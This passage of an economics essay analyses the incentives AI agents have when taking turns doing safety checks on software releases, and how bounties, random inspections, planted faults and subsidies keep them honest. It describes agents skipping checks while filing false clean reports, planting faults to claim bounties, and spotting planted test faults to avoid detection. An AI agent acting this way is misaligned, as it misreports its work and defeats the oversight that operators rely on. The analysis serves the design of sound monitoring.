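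The problem is more serious when a check takes more points from the agent doing it. If a check takes 3 points, an agent that secretly skips its turn ends up worse off, so the rota needs no verification as long as the agent bears the harm from a missed fault. At 5.5 points, skipping leaves the agent half a point better off, so the rota works only if somebody notices the skipped turn and the agent is fined.

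Side payments have the same weakness. In the 5.5-point version, an agent that checks alone and collects a 2.75-point payment ends up with 2.25 points. If it collects the payment for a false report instead, it ends up with 2.75, and its partner loses 2.75 without getting a check in return. In the 3-point version, an honest check still earns more than a false report, at 3.5 points against 1.5.

Economists call this problem moral hazard, because a worker whose effort nobody can see has a reason to do less. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, recommend paying for results instead. For a safety check, the operators could pay a bounty for each fault found, since the agent can prove that it found a fault by demonstrating it. If a check finds a fault in 8 per cent of releases, as in the earlier example, a bounty above 6.25 points more than makes up, on average, for the half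 point that an agent loses by checking. Only the agent on duty should be eligible, because otherwise both agents may search. An agent that also writes code for the package shouldn't be eligible, since it could plant faults to collect the bounty.

Another option is occasional inspection. Suppose an inspection reliably shows whether a check took place and takes 5.5 points, as much as the check itself. If somebody inspects one release in ten, a fine of more than 5 points for skipping a turn is enough to deter it. The inspections take an average of 0.55 points per release from the pair's total of 4.5.

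Inspectors can do better by choosing what to inspect. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, in which a user couldn't see whether a provider had answered with its best model or a cheaper one. The answer's length was a free but unreliable clue. Under the best contract, the user paid for a closer inspection only when the answer was short, and was 14 per cent better off than with the best simpler scheme. For a safety check, computing time could be a similar clue, and inspectors could examine clean reports that arrived suspiciously fast.

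An operator could also plant known faults. If an honest check catches 80 per cent of them, a single miss is weak evidence that the agent skipped the check, but an honest agent would miss three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. The method fails if the agent can recognise the planted faults. Records from the computer that runs the tests are harder to fake than the agent's own report, but they show only that the tests ran, not whether the agent examined the results.

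Payments and fines also have to affect whatever determines the agent's behaviour. A fine on the operator, for example, works only if the operator adjusts the agent in response. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen assume that AI agents act as if they were maximising money, partly because the companies that build them do. They call the evidence for this assumption preliminary.

Where verification takes too many resources, subsidizing the work may be the better remedy. Suppose the operators share a test server that covers 1 of the 5.5 points a check requires. The subsidy comes as computing time that only the tests can use, so an agent can't collect it by lying. The agent on duty now spends 4.5 points on a check that brings it 5, so the game is a Snowdrift game and the agents keep to the rota without a fine.
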